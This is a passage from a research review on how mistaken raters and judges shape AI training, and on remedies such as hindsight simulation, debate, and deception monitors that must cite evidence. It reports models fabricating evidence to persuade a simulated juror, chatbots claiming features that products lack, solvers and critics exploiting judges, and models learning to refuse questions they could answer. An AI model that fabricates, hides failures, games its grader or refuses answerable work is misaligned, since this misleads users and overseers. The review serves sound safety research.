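The prosecutor fabricated more against the stubborn juror than against the neutral one. With the smaller model, 73% of games against the neutral juror contained at least one fabricated claim after training, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn juror. A high standard of proof did not protect a juror who assumed that all the evidence was real, because the prosecutor needed more evidence to meet it and the easiest way to get more was to invent it.

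To test whether the models could recognise their own fabrications, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from before, during and after training, and asked each version of the model whether the claims were accurate facts about the case. Later versions accepted more of the same false claims as true, and both models made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor in the middle of a trial. Some of the fabrications may therefore have been errors that the model no longer recognised. This makes questioning a trained system about its work less reliable, because an honest answer could still be wrong.

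### Which remedies worked on the prosecutor

Wei and colleagues counted how often the prosecutor used any of 11 unacceptable tactics, such as inventing evidence, distorting it or telling the juror what to believe. They then tried several remedies with the stubborn juror.

| Remedy | Change in unacceptable tactics per game (smaller model, larger model) | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions listing permitted and forbidden tactics | −6%, −14% before training | Faded during training |
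| The same instructions, plus clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −45%, −16% before training | Faded, but some benefit remained |
| Instructions, plus a penalty for each unacceptable tactic | −57%, −55% after 200 steps | Yes |
| Instructions, clean examples and the penalty | −72%, −61% after 200 steps | Yes |
| Training the model to recognise fabrications | Almost none after 100 steps | No benefit to keep |

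Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last row, where the models became almost perfect at recognising fabricated claims but kept making them because the reward for persuading the juror had not changed.

The penalty worked better because it changed the reward. The language model that played the juror also acted as the automated auditor that applied the penalty. As the auditor, it could compare the prosecutor's claims with the full list of evidence, so the improvement did not depend on a more capable rater. But models trained with the penalty became much less persuasive than those trained without it. The penalty was also less effective against false and distorted evidence than against attempts to pressure the juror.

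Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts in a sample of 30 games, although they saw those verdicts before giving their own. The simulated juror is the weaker part of the experiment. Real jurors might dismiss surveillance video in a Victorian trial as absurd, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that simulated jurors may not respond as people do.

### Teaching a model when to say "I don't know"

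The rater in both of those experiments was too trusting. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied an automated judge that was too strict. In 814 training runs, they taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer. In each run, they trained the model on 750 questions and then tested it on new ones.

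Most of the judges were about the same size as the models in training and did not see the correct answers. A judge estimated the probability that each answer was right and accepted the answer if that probability reached a threshold the researchers had set. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer almost everything. Developers could raise the threshold, but a strict judge also rejects many right answers. At the strictest setting, the same judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, despite giving it a 96% chance of being correct.

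A judge's wrong verdicts on single answers have little effect on how a model answers new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the model had memorised what that judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Doubts about a whole category did spread to new questions. Llama, the larger model, originally gave correct answers to 12 training questions about the capitals of former states, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day countries like Kazakhstan.

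To check whether those few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capital questions when the grader accepted all 12, and 90% when it rejected them all. In a similar test at a strict setting, Llama refused 85% when the grader rejected only four of the 12.

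Llama also refused to answer more often than the judges used to train it required. At the strictest setting, it declined to name most of the capitals of former states that its own judge would have accepted. It could still produce them, though. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital about 95% of the time.

This is a loss of useful answers rather than deception. A right answer is worth 1, but if the judge will reject it, the model scores higher by saying "I don't know", which gets 0.5. This resembles what Lang and colleagues call overjustification, because the model gives up true value to avoid being underestimated.

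### Why the averages and the vote did not help

Developers who checked only overall accuracy and abstention rate would probably have missed the problem. Only 11 of the 750 questions in the ordinary test set were about former-state capitals that Llama knew, so losing all of them would change the totals by about 1.5 percentage points. In the test with the 12 altered verdicts, the models that lost the category abstained slightly less overall (6%) than the ones that kept it (8%).

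A strict judge changed which questions the models refused without raising the total. Yue and Vance compared models trained by these judges with models whose grader rejected right answers at random, matching the two groups on how often they abstained. Per 100 new questions, the judge-trained models refused 25.5 that they could have answered correctly, and the others refused 26.6. Developers can see the change only if they count refusals separately for each kind of question.

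Combining several judges did not help either, because the judges made the same mistakes even though they came from different developers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others rejected it too in 76–88% of cases. If five judges each wrongly rejected 30% of right answers independently, a majority vote would reject only 16%. With the threshold set so that the five-judge vote accepted 35% of answers, the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state capitals, and the two models trained with it refused 85% and 95% of the questions in that category. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with it.

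### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge or an answer key. They first asked the model each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they rewarded that answer during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

On a 100-point scale, this method averaged just 0.2 points below training with the answer key on new questions, across two models and three question sets. The models refused to name only 9% and 11% of the former states' capitals they had known.

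A grader with no knowledge can match an answer key because the key's knowledge mostly helped on the training questions. A reward can only favour answers that the model already gives, and the grader is not available on new questions. The model can still rely on its own confidence there, and it can learn to do so from its own votes. Yue and Vance estimate that the knowledge of even the best-informed graders corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred.

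The method fails if the model is consistently wrong. On one set of questions, the smaller model was right only half the time even when 29 of its 32 answers agreed. Rewarding agreement among 20 answers taught it to answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Requiring 27 answers to agree fixed this, but developers would need some questions with known answers to choose that threshold. A far stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 2 points above the majority method on average and did not cause the models to lose the former-state capitals.

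### Errors that a model can recognise

In all three experiments, the models learned from rater errors that followed a pattern the models could recognise. Simulated users never saw a failed booking, the juror always had reason to believe invented evidence, and the strict judges doubted the capitals of former states. A model can learn a rule from consistent errors and apply it to new cases, but it can only memorise scattered errors one at a time. This fits Friedl and colleagues' distinction between mistakes that a system can and cannot learn to predict.

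Only Yue and Vance compared the two kinds of error directly, and they found that scattered errors can also do damage when there are enough of them. One of their answer keys wrongly rejected more than a third of right answers, across all kinds of question. With that key, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and the other model answered "I don't know" to every question in four of six runs.

It is unclear how far these results extend. None of the three teams trained a model with more than 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading systems. Yue and Vance's finding also comes from short factual questions. They looked for a similar blind spot in judges of open-ended requests, but the wrong rejections did not concentrate in any category, so they could not test whether such a blind spot would spread.

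They do suggest a check that developers could run before training. The judge scores the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time, and the developers count its rejections by category. About nine in ten of those answers were right in their main test, so if the judge rejects most of the answers in a category, the model will probably learn to stop giving them. The check would help find judges that are too strict. Finding categories where a judge is too lenient is harder, because developers would need to know which accepted answers are wrong.

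## Changing what raters know and what they are asked

A rater who approves report B, the flawless-looking report of a failed installation, would discover the mistake by trying to run the program, but developers usually collect the rating before then. They could show raters the consequences first, help them check the work, let them say they are unsure, or pay for a few better-informed ratings. Raters who don't realize they are missing something won't ask for this help, so developers have to provide it unasked.

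### Rating after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two things a rating could measure. *Foresight value* is how well the rater, after reading the AI system's output, expects things to turn out. *Hindsight value* is how well things turn out once the rater has acted on it. A system can raise foresight value by making people too optimistic, but hindsight value rises only if they get better results.

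Real consequences can take a long time to appear, and some are harmful. Liang and colleagues therefore propose *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model predicts what the person would do after reading the output and what would happen next. The rater sees this prediction before giving a rating.

Their theorem covers a Boltzmann-rational rater who sees the first N steps of the aftermath. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and γ is the factor that makes later steps count for less. The gap in value that drives the rater's choice then differs from the full gap by at most

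γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and 0.05 when N is 50. The bound covers error from consequences that arrive too late for the rater to see, but not error from a simulation that gets the consequences wrong.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised shoppers, diners and students choosing a course. In the shopping test, a customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations. Buying a product without the feature was worth −1, buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on its price.

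Training a small model, Llama-2-7B, on ratings given straight after the conversation raised customer satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered the average true value to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training with simulated outcomes led to lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher true value, 0.18.

They then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B.

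| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the purchase was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that hindsight helps people who do not know they need help, because the second rating fell without anyone having to suspect the chatbot. However, these shoppers only tested the finished models, and the ratings used in training came from the simulated customer. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in only ten scenarios, though it agreed with the majority in all of them.

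The simulation does not have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulation, as long as the model that predicts outcomes does not read the chatbot's claims. When they replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, less accurate model, true value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the task was easy to simulate, because it only required comparing a product with a requirement. Predicting how a legal memo will fare in court is much harder. If a simulator consistently leaves out one kind of failure, raters will overlook it too, and training will reward it.

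An accurate outcome can also fail to show that there was a better choice, because raters in these experiments saw only the result of the choice they made. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with hindsight told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer would learn that the dishwasher was suitable but not that a cheaper one existed.

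### Evidence or verdicts

Often no outcome is available, so the rater has to check the work directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of AI assistance makes people better at this. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The researchers analysed 280 sentences for which the assistant reported low confidence.

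Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help improved accuracy significantly. When the assistant's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. It did not lower accuracy when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

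For report B, the equivalent would be for the assistant to quote the line of the log that records the error. If the line appeared beside the report, even a rater who saw no reason to open the log would see it. The assistant would need access to the log.

The benefit did not last. After raters had more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

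A larger experiment shows how a model that helps raters can pass on its own blind spots. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans, and took the majority answer of three raters for each question. Some raters saw a model's three best answers with a short reason for each. Others received the task in smaller parts, with the parts the model was confident about already filled in.

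Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on questions the model got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. Raters also caught fewer unsafe plans, 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the divided task, compared with 89.7% without help. Although the list was in random order and didn't show the model's confidence, raters seldom chose the right answer when the model's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right.

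Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the change. The pattern is still worrying for developers who want human ratings to correct a model's mistakes, because help that makes raters agree with the model removes the disagreements those corrections depend on. An average accuracy score may not show this loss.

### Critics and debates

Developers can also help raters by having a model critique the work they are rating. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, includes this method. It also warns that a rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

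*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic during training. One copy of a Gemini model answered a mathematics problem, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model, in place of a person, judged whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that favoured its solution, and the critic received the rest.

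Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Its reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked at 72.6% and begun to fall. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on checked answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. Keeping accuracy high may matter more than raising its peak by two points, because developers who cannot check the answers would not know when to stop training.

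The critic was rewarded for winning, whether or not it was right. In early runs with no word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also restricted what an honest critic could explain. The judge could read the whole solution, so the experiment is evidence about raters who lack competence, not about raters who cannot see part of the work.

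In a full *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the true answer half the time and the false one otherwise. People chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners, and chose again after reading the arguments.

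Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser left it at about 50%. The rise probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the group started below chance and people who ignored the debate and guessed again would have scored about 50%. Automated judges did not reliably improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

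*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single adviser, in this case for claims about COVID-19. When an adviser argued against people's existing beliefs, the accuracy of those with mainstream views dropped from 65.5% to 52.6%. An opponent who can rebut the adviser offers some protection against this drop.

The protection is incomplete, because a debater can win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories and in some of them gave one side a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

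Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the trick. Of those who did, 48% picked that side, compared with 63% of the others, possibly because they discounted the manipulation once they noticed it. Liu and colleagues instructed the debaters to use these tricks and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one automated judge, so they did not test whether training would produce such tricks. Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critics suggest that it could.

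Debate may also work less well when raters know which answer the AI system favours. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a model was right most of the time and let them question it. The model's initial answers were right 75% of the time, and the people who consulted it were right 71% of the time. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

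In a second study, people checked a model's answers by searching the web, and they became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. This is a concern with unaware raters, who might search for confirmation of what they already believe.

### Letting raters admit doubt

It would be cheaper to let raters state how confident they are, declare a tie or decline to judge. This should record any doubt they already have. Suppose a rater earns 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.9 for declining. They should decline whenever they think they are more than 10% likely to be wrong.

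If one in five clean reports hides a failure, a calibrated rater will decline to approve a clean report. An unaware rater who thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 1% will approve it, expecting to average 0.99 points but actually averaging 0.8. Changing the number of points for declining would not solve this, because the rater would compare that number with a mistaken estimate. Allowing ties would not help either, because a tie means that the rater believes two outputs are equally good, and the unaware rater believes the clean report is better.

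When raters decline to answer, the remaining ratings can even get worse. Of 100 people comparing reports A and B, 40 might suspect a hidden failure in B and prefer A, while the other 60 suspect nothing and prefer B. If everyone has to choose, A gets 40% of the votes. If half of the suspicious raters decline and developers discard their answers, A gets only 20 of 80 votes, or 25%. Developers should therefore treat a refusal as a reason to inspect the output, instead of removing the comparison as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

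Raters' stated confidence can help identify which of their verdicts are right, but only partly. Carro and colleagues asked people how confident they were after reading a debate. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident verdicts made up only 27.6% of the total. Keeping only them would have raised accuracy, but a quarter of those kept would still have been wrong.

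Shi and colleagues used confidence to decide whether to trust the raters or the model on each question. Always picking whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and ways of pairing people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the better of the two sources alone.

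There is less evidence about letting raters decline to judge. Jain and colleagues gave raters the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a wrong answer, so their experiment does not show how much the option could help. A fair test would give only some raters the option to decline, use work whose faults the researchers already know, and count how many faults raters missed when they did give a verdict.

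Such an option should also take little effort to use. In the experiment on emissions figures, Beck and colleagues required some workers to supply the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These workers accepted more errors than those who only had to mark the suggestion. Requiring a written reason for declining could similarly discourage raters from using the option.

Automated judges can report uncertainty too, but developers have to ask what it measures. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to predict the share of raters who would prefer each answer. This preserves disagreement that a single verdict would hide. But such a judge is calibrated to the raters' opinions, even when those opinions are wrong. If 95% of raters mistakenly approve report B because they suspect nothing, a perfectly calibrated judge will output 95%.

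### A few informed ratings among many cheap ones

The remaining option is to give some raters the full log, expert help, or an afternoon to test the program. Developers can't afford this for every output, so they have to decide how to divide their budget.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the trade-off on reading and common-sense questions with known answers. They priced correct labels at $1 each and cheap ones at $0.10. The cheap labels came from a small language model and contained mistakes. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model on the cheap labels first, then on the correct ones.

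With a budget of $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best, because a few dozen correct labels were not enough to teach the task. With $1,024 or more, buying only or almost only correct labels worked best. Between those budgets, a mixture was best. At about $257, for example, the model reached 77% accuracy when roughly nine labels in ten were cheap, which at these prices meant spending about half of the money on each kind.

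These thresholds apply only to the experiment's tasks and invented prices. More capable models needed fewer correct labels. The cheap labels came from a model that had learned from correct answers, so its mistakes may differ from those of unaware raters. If raters consistently approve concealed failures, cheap ratings will be less useful than the experiment suggests.

Li and colleagues recommend spreading cheap labels over many comparisons. For the same number of labels, they got better results from one label on each of 50,000 comparisons than from ten labels on each of 5,000. They used a different training method for each dataset, so the method may explain part of the difference.

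Which outputs get the expensive ratings also matters. Mallen and Belrose tried *uncertainty sampling*, which buys correct labels for the questions on which the partly trained model is closest to 50–50. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it did not help at larger budgets. Uncertainty sampling would also be a poor way to find unaware raters' mistakes. A model trained on their approvals will assign a high probability to clean reports being good, so those reports will not be selected for checking.

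Random checks avoid this problem. If 17% of clean reports hide a failure, inspecting 20 of them will reveal at least one failure about 97% of the time. By inspecting 100, developers could estimate the rate to within about 7 percentage points, enough to show that a rater who believes it is 5% is probably wrong. Developers should also sample each kind of task separately. If the hidden failures all come from a package that accounts for 1% of installations, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of including none of them.

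If developers also ask ordinary raters beforehand how often they expect checks against the log to overturn their verdicts, the results will show on which kinds of task the raters don't know the limits of their knowledge. Developers could then tell the raters the results, send those tasks to informed raters in future, or correct existing ratings.

Jain and colleagues' work illustrates how reliable labels can direct people's effort. Trusted verdicts on 1,918 sentences showed that their AI fact-checker was more accurate than ordinary raters overall but less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Using the raters' majority verdict on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters also had the quoted evidence.

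They chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated. Shi and colleagues chose their cut-offs on separate questions and found no average benefit, although their tasks were also harder and more varied. Developers would need new trusted labels whenever the model or the work changed, and for work such as a difficult mathematical proof, there may be nobody who can supply them.

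## Changing how the learner uses the ratings

However good the tools are, some raters will not open the log. Developers can instead change how training uses those raters' verdicts. They can give doubtful ratings less weight, correct for the raters' usual errors, penalise the AI system for leaving people with false beliefs, or train a second model to look for what the raters missed. All of these methods require information that the ratings do not contain.

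### Comparing raters with each other

The cheapest place to look for unreliable ratings is the ratings themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has a true preference, and estimates those preferences together with each rater's reliability. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a separate β:

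P(rater k picks a over b) = σ(β_k(r(a) − r(b))).

The learner gives ratings a lot of weight if β_k is large and almost none if β_k is near zero. If β_k is negative, the learner reverses the rater's choices.

But flipping the sign of every score and every β_k leaves the predictions unchanged, so the learner cannot tell from the ratings whether most raters are right or most are reliably wrong. Hosseini and colleagues must assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations where this was true, their method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

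The assumption fails when most raters share a blind spot. If 90 of 100 raters approve reports that hide failures, and the other ten reject them because they have read the logs, the learner will treat the ten as less reliable. A single β_k per rater also cannot represent someone who judges visible faults well and hidden ones badly.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a similar problem for systems that imitate an expert. Suppose the expert picks A 80% of the time and B the rest. They may always intend A and choose B by mistake, or they may intend B a fifth of the time and make no mistakes. A learner that does not know the error rate cannot tell which is true. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a learner that assumes nothing about a person's errors also has no safe policy. For any policy it adopts, some set of values that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss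 at least half the largest possible.

### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in an outside opinion. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and training sets β for that rating to

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ marks where discounting begins, and k controls how sharply β falls. On the larger of their two datasets, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β is 0.95 for a rating with D = 0.3 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.5.

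The method can overturn a majority because D depends on the answer the rater chose and not only on the question. Suppose three ratings favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. When the two scores are equal, each rating moves them in proportion to its β. If every β is 0.5, the biased answer wins by 1.5 to 0.5, and lowering every β equally doesn't change which answer wins. So no single β in the Boltzmann formula can overturn the majority. If the biased choices get 0.05 and the correct one gets 0.95, the correct answer wins by 0.95 to 0.15. However, the method no longer describes how anyone chooses, since the predicted probabilities of the two possible choices don't add up to 1.

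*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) had earlier adjusted the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback should match their true values. The resulting reward models gave more weight to factuality. Horter and colleagues object that this method estimates reliability from the situation rather than from the rater's response. On their smaller dataset, estimating reliability from the question alone gave 9.4% accuracy, about the same as using a fixed β. Using the chosen answer raised accuracy to 54.6%.

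The main test covered 29 biases, including anchoring bias, which can lead a doctor to give too much weight to an initial diagnosis and too little to later evidence. The researchers took questions with known answers and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, without using human raters. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training on these labels with a fixed β lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the variable β raised it to 67.6%.

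This large effect depended on the accuracy of the language model judge that estimated D. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also improved the judge's verdicts by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where they were backwards, then reversing them.

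A judge that read only the installation reports would have to treat approvals of reports B and C alike, but if it also read the log, it could discount the approvals of B. Even then, if every rater approves hidden failures, discounting those approvals leaves the learner with no evidence that hidden failures are bad.

### Correcting for known error rates

Instead of deciding which verdicts to doubt, developers can estimate how often verdicts are wrong and adjust all of them. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for AI systems that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An automated judge saw the instruction and the final screenshot and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure. If f is the share of failures it accepts and m is the share of successes it rejects, the corrected reward is

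(verdict − f) / (1 − f − m).

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, an approval is worth 1.14 and a rejection −0.29. A real success receives an average of 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1, and a real failure averages 0. The judge has to be better than chance, meaning that f + m is below 1. As the sum approaches 1, the division magnifies every random error.

Sumyk and Kosovan estimated f and m by setting aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and labelling whether the agent had really succeeded. Training with corrected rewards raised success rates on three benchmarks by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agent and 5.1 points over training on raw verdicts.

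The second gain is a little puzzling because, if the error rates are fixed, the correction scales and shifts every reward by the same amounts, which leaves the same policy with the highest expected reward. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this, and add that the scale of rewards can still affect training in practice. So the extra 5.1 points probably come from how training proceeded rather than from a better target.

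The assumption of fixed rates is also the main weakness when raters are unaware of their limits. In the earlier example of 1,000 installations with 200 failures, suppose raters approve every clean report and reject every disclosed failure. Before training, the assistant hides 40 failures, so f = 0.2 and m = 0. The corrected reward is then 1 for an approval and −0.25 for a rejection, and its average over all 1,000 reports is 0.8, the true success rate. After training, the assistant hides 160 failures. If f is still set to 0.2, the average corrected reward rises to 0.95, although the assistant still succeeds 80% of the time.

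The corrected reward increases the incentive to conceal failures, because a hidden failure now earns 1.25 more than a disclosed one, up from 1. Measuring f again after training would correct the average, but B would still get the same reward as C. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that a judge's error rates may shift as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for each type of task.

### How much it helps to know where raters fail

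*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) makes a claim that its theorem does not support. Its abstract concludes that when feedback is biased in some contexts, any learner that cannot identify those contexts needs exponentially many samples, while one that can identify them does not.

The learner has to decide which of two reward functions is the true one. They differ only in a fixed share α of contexts, and contexts arrive independently. In the affected contexts, the rater gives one answer with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, depending on which reward function is true. Ratings elsewhere carry no information about the choice. If a wrong decision costs γ, the theorem shows that after n ratings

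expected loss ≥ (γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small.

The right-hand side shrinks exponentially as n grows. Rearranging the inequality shows that reducing the loss to η takes at least ln(γ/4η)/(ακ) ratings. For a learner that can recognise the affected contexts, the paper proves that ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) contexts are enough on average. Both numbers grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), and neither is exponential.

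Suppose that α is 1%, ε is 0.1 and developers want to cut the loss to 1% of γ. If they don't know where the problem lies, they need at least about 4,000 ratings. If they do know, about 23,000 contexts are guaranteed to be enough. The second number is larger only because it is a guarantee, while the first is a minimum. Developers who know where the problem lies could skip the unaffected contexts and pay for ratings on only about 230 of the 23,000. This hundredfold saving comes from the 1% share of contexts that are affected, and it is not exponential.

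All of this requires ε to be above zero. If raters have never thought of hidden failures, they give the same ratings however bad a hidden failure would be, so ε is zero and no number of ratings is enough. Even a learner that knew exactly which reports were affected would need someone better informed to rate them.

### Penalising false beliefs

Developers could also leave the ratings alone and penalise the harm that an unaware rater cannot report. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves a listener away from the truth. They call this *belief misalignment*:

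(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of the speaker's messages.

The distance adds up the listener's errors over a list of facts. Suppose a house has no garage, and a seller's message raises a buyer's probability that it has one from 50% to 90%. The distance grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so the score is 0.4. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness. This measure had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, higher than four alternatives, including a count of false statements (0.61).

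Summing the changes lets a welcome truth offset a lie. If the same message also truthfully tells the buyer that the house has a large garden, and raises that belief from 50% to 90% too, the total change is zero. Developers could prevent this by penalising each false belief separately.

The measure also gives an odd result for unaware raters. If a rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 1% both before and after reading report B, the report scores zero because the rater's belief has not changed. Used as a training penalty, the measure would still reward the assistant for disclosing the failure, because disclosure would move the rater's belief almost all the way to the truth and score about −0.99.

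In the training experiment, one language model played a seller trying to persuade a buyer to visit a house, and another played the buyer, who had no reason to suspect deception. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the seller from Llama-3.1-8B, rewarding it for reducing belief misalignment.

| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
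| Trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The penalty cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version. The reward fell by about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues describe the loss in task performance as insignificant. Some of that drop comes from honesty, since a buyer who wants a garage should not visit this house. Some may come from the training method, because another seller, trained only to maximise task reward, also had a reward of 0.40. Imitating filtered conversations achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in misalignment with almost no loss of reward, which may be the better trade-off. Instructing a model to be truthful was unreliable. One large model with that instruction scored 0.75 for misalignment, worse than any seller in the table.

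To calculate the penalty, developers need the true facts and an estimate of what the listener believes. The researchers had written the facts about each house themselves, and a language model estimated the buyer's beliefs. Belief-aware RLHF also needs an estimate of the rater's beliefs, but it tries to infer the rater's values too, which the penalty does not require. Nobody has a list of true facts for most of the work that raters cannot check. Developers would have to train on tasks where they do have one and hope that the honesty carried over to other tasks. The seller was tested on new conversations about the same task, which give little evidence of whether it would.

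### A monitor that must cite evidence

Often nobody has listed the facts, but a full record exists, such as the installation log. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the *monitor*, reads that record and reports any deception. It must identify the behaviour, quote evidence and explain how the two are connected. A third model, the *verifier*, checks the claim. For report B, the monitor might quote the error line from the log next to the statement that the installation succeeded.

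The agent receives the rater's reward minus λ times the score the verifier gives to any deception it confirms. An ideal verifier would give the monitor +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, such as a false accusation or a missed deception. The monitor trains on these scores while the agent trains, so it can adapt as the agent's behaviour changes.

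Real verifiers make mistakes. Let ε now be the largest amount by which the verifier's average score for any claim differs from the ideal score. If the agent has done nothing wrong, a monitor that says so scores at least −ε, while one that invents an accusation scores at most −c + ε. Honesty is certain to pay better only if

ε < c/2.

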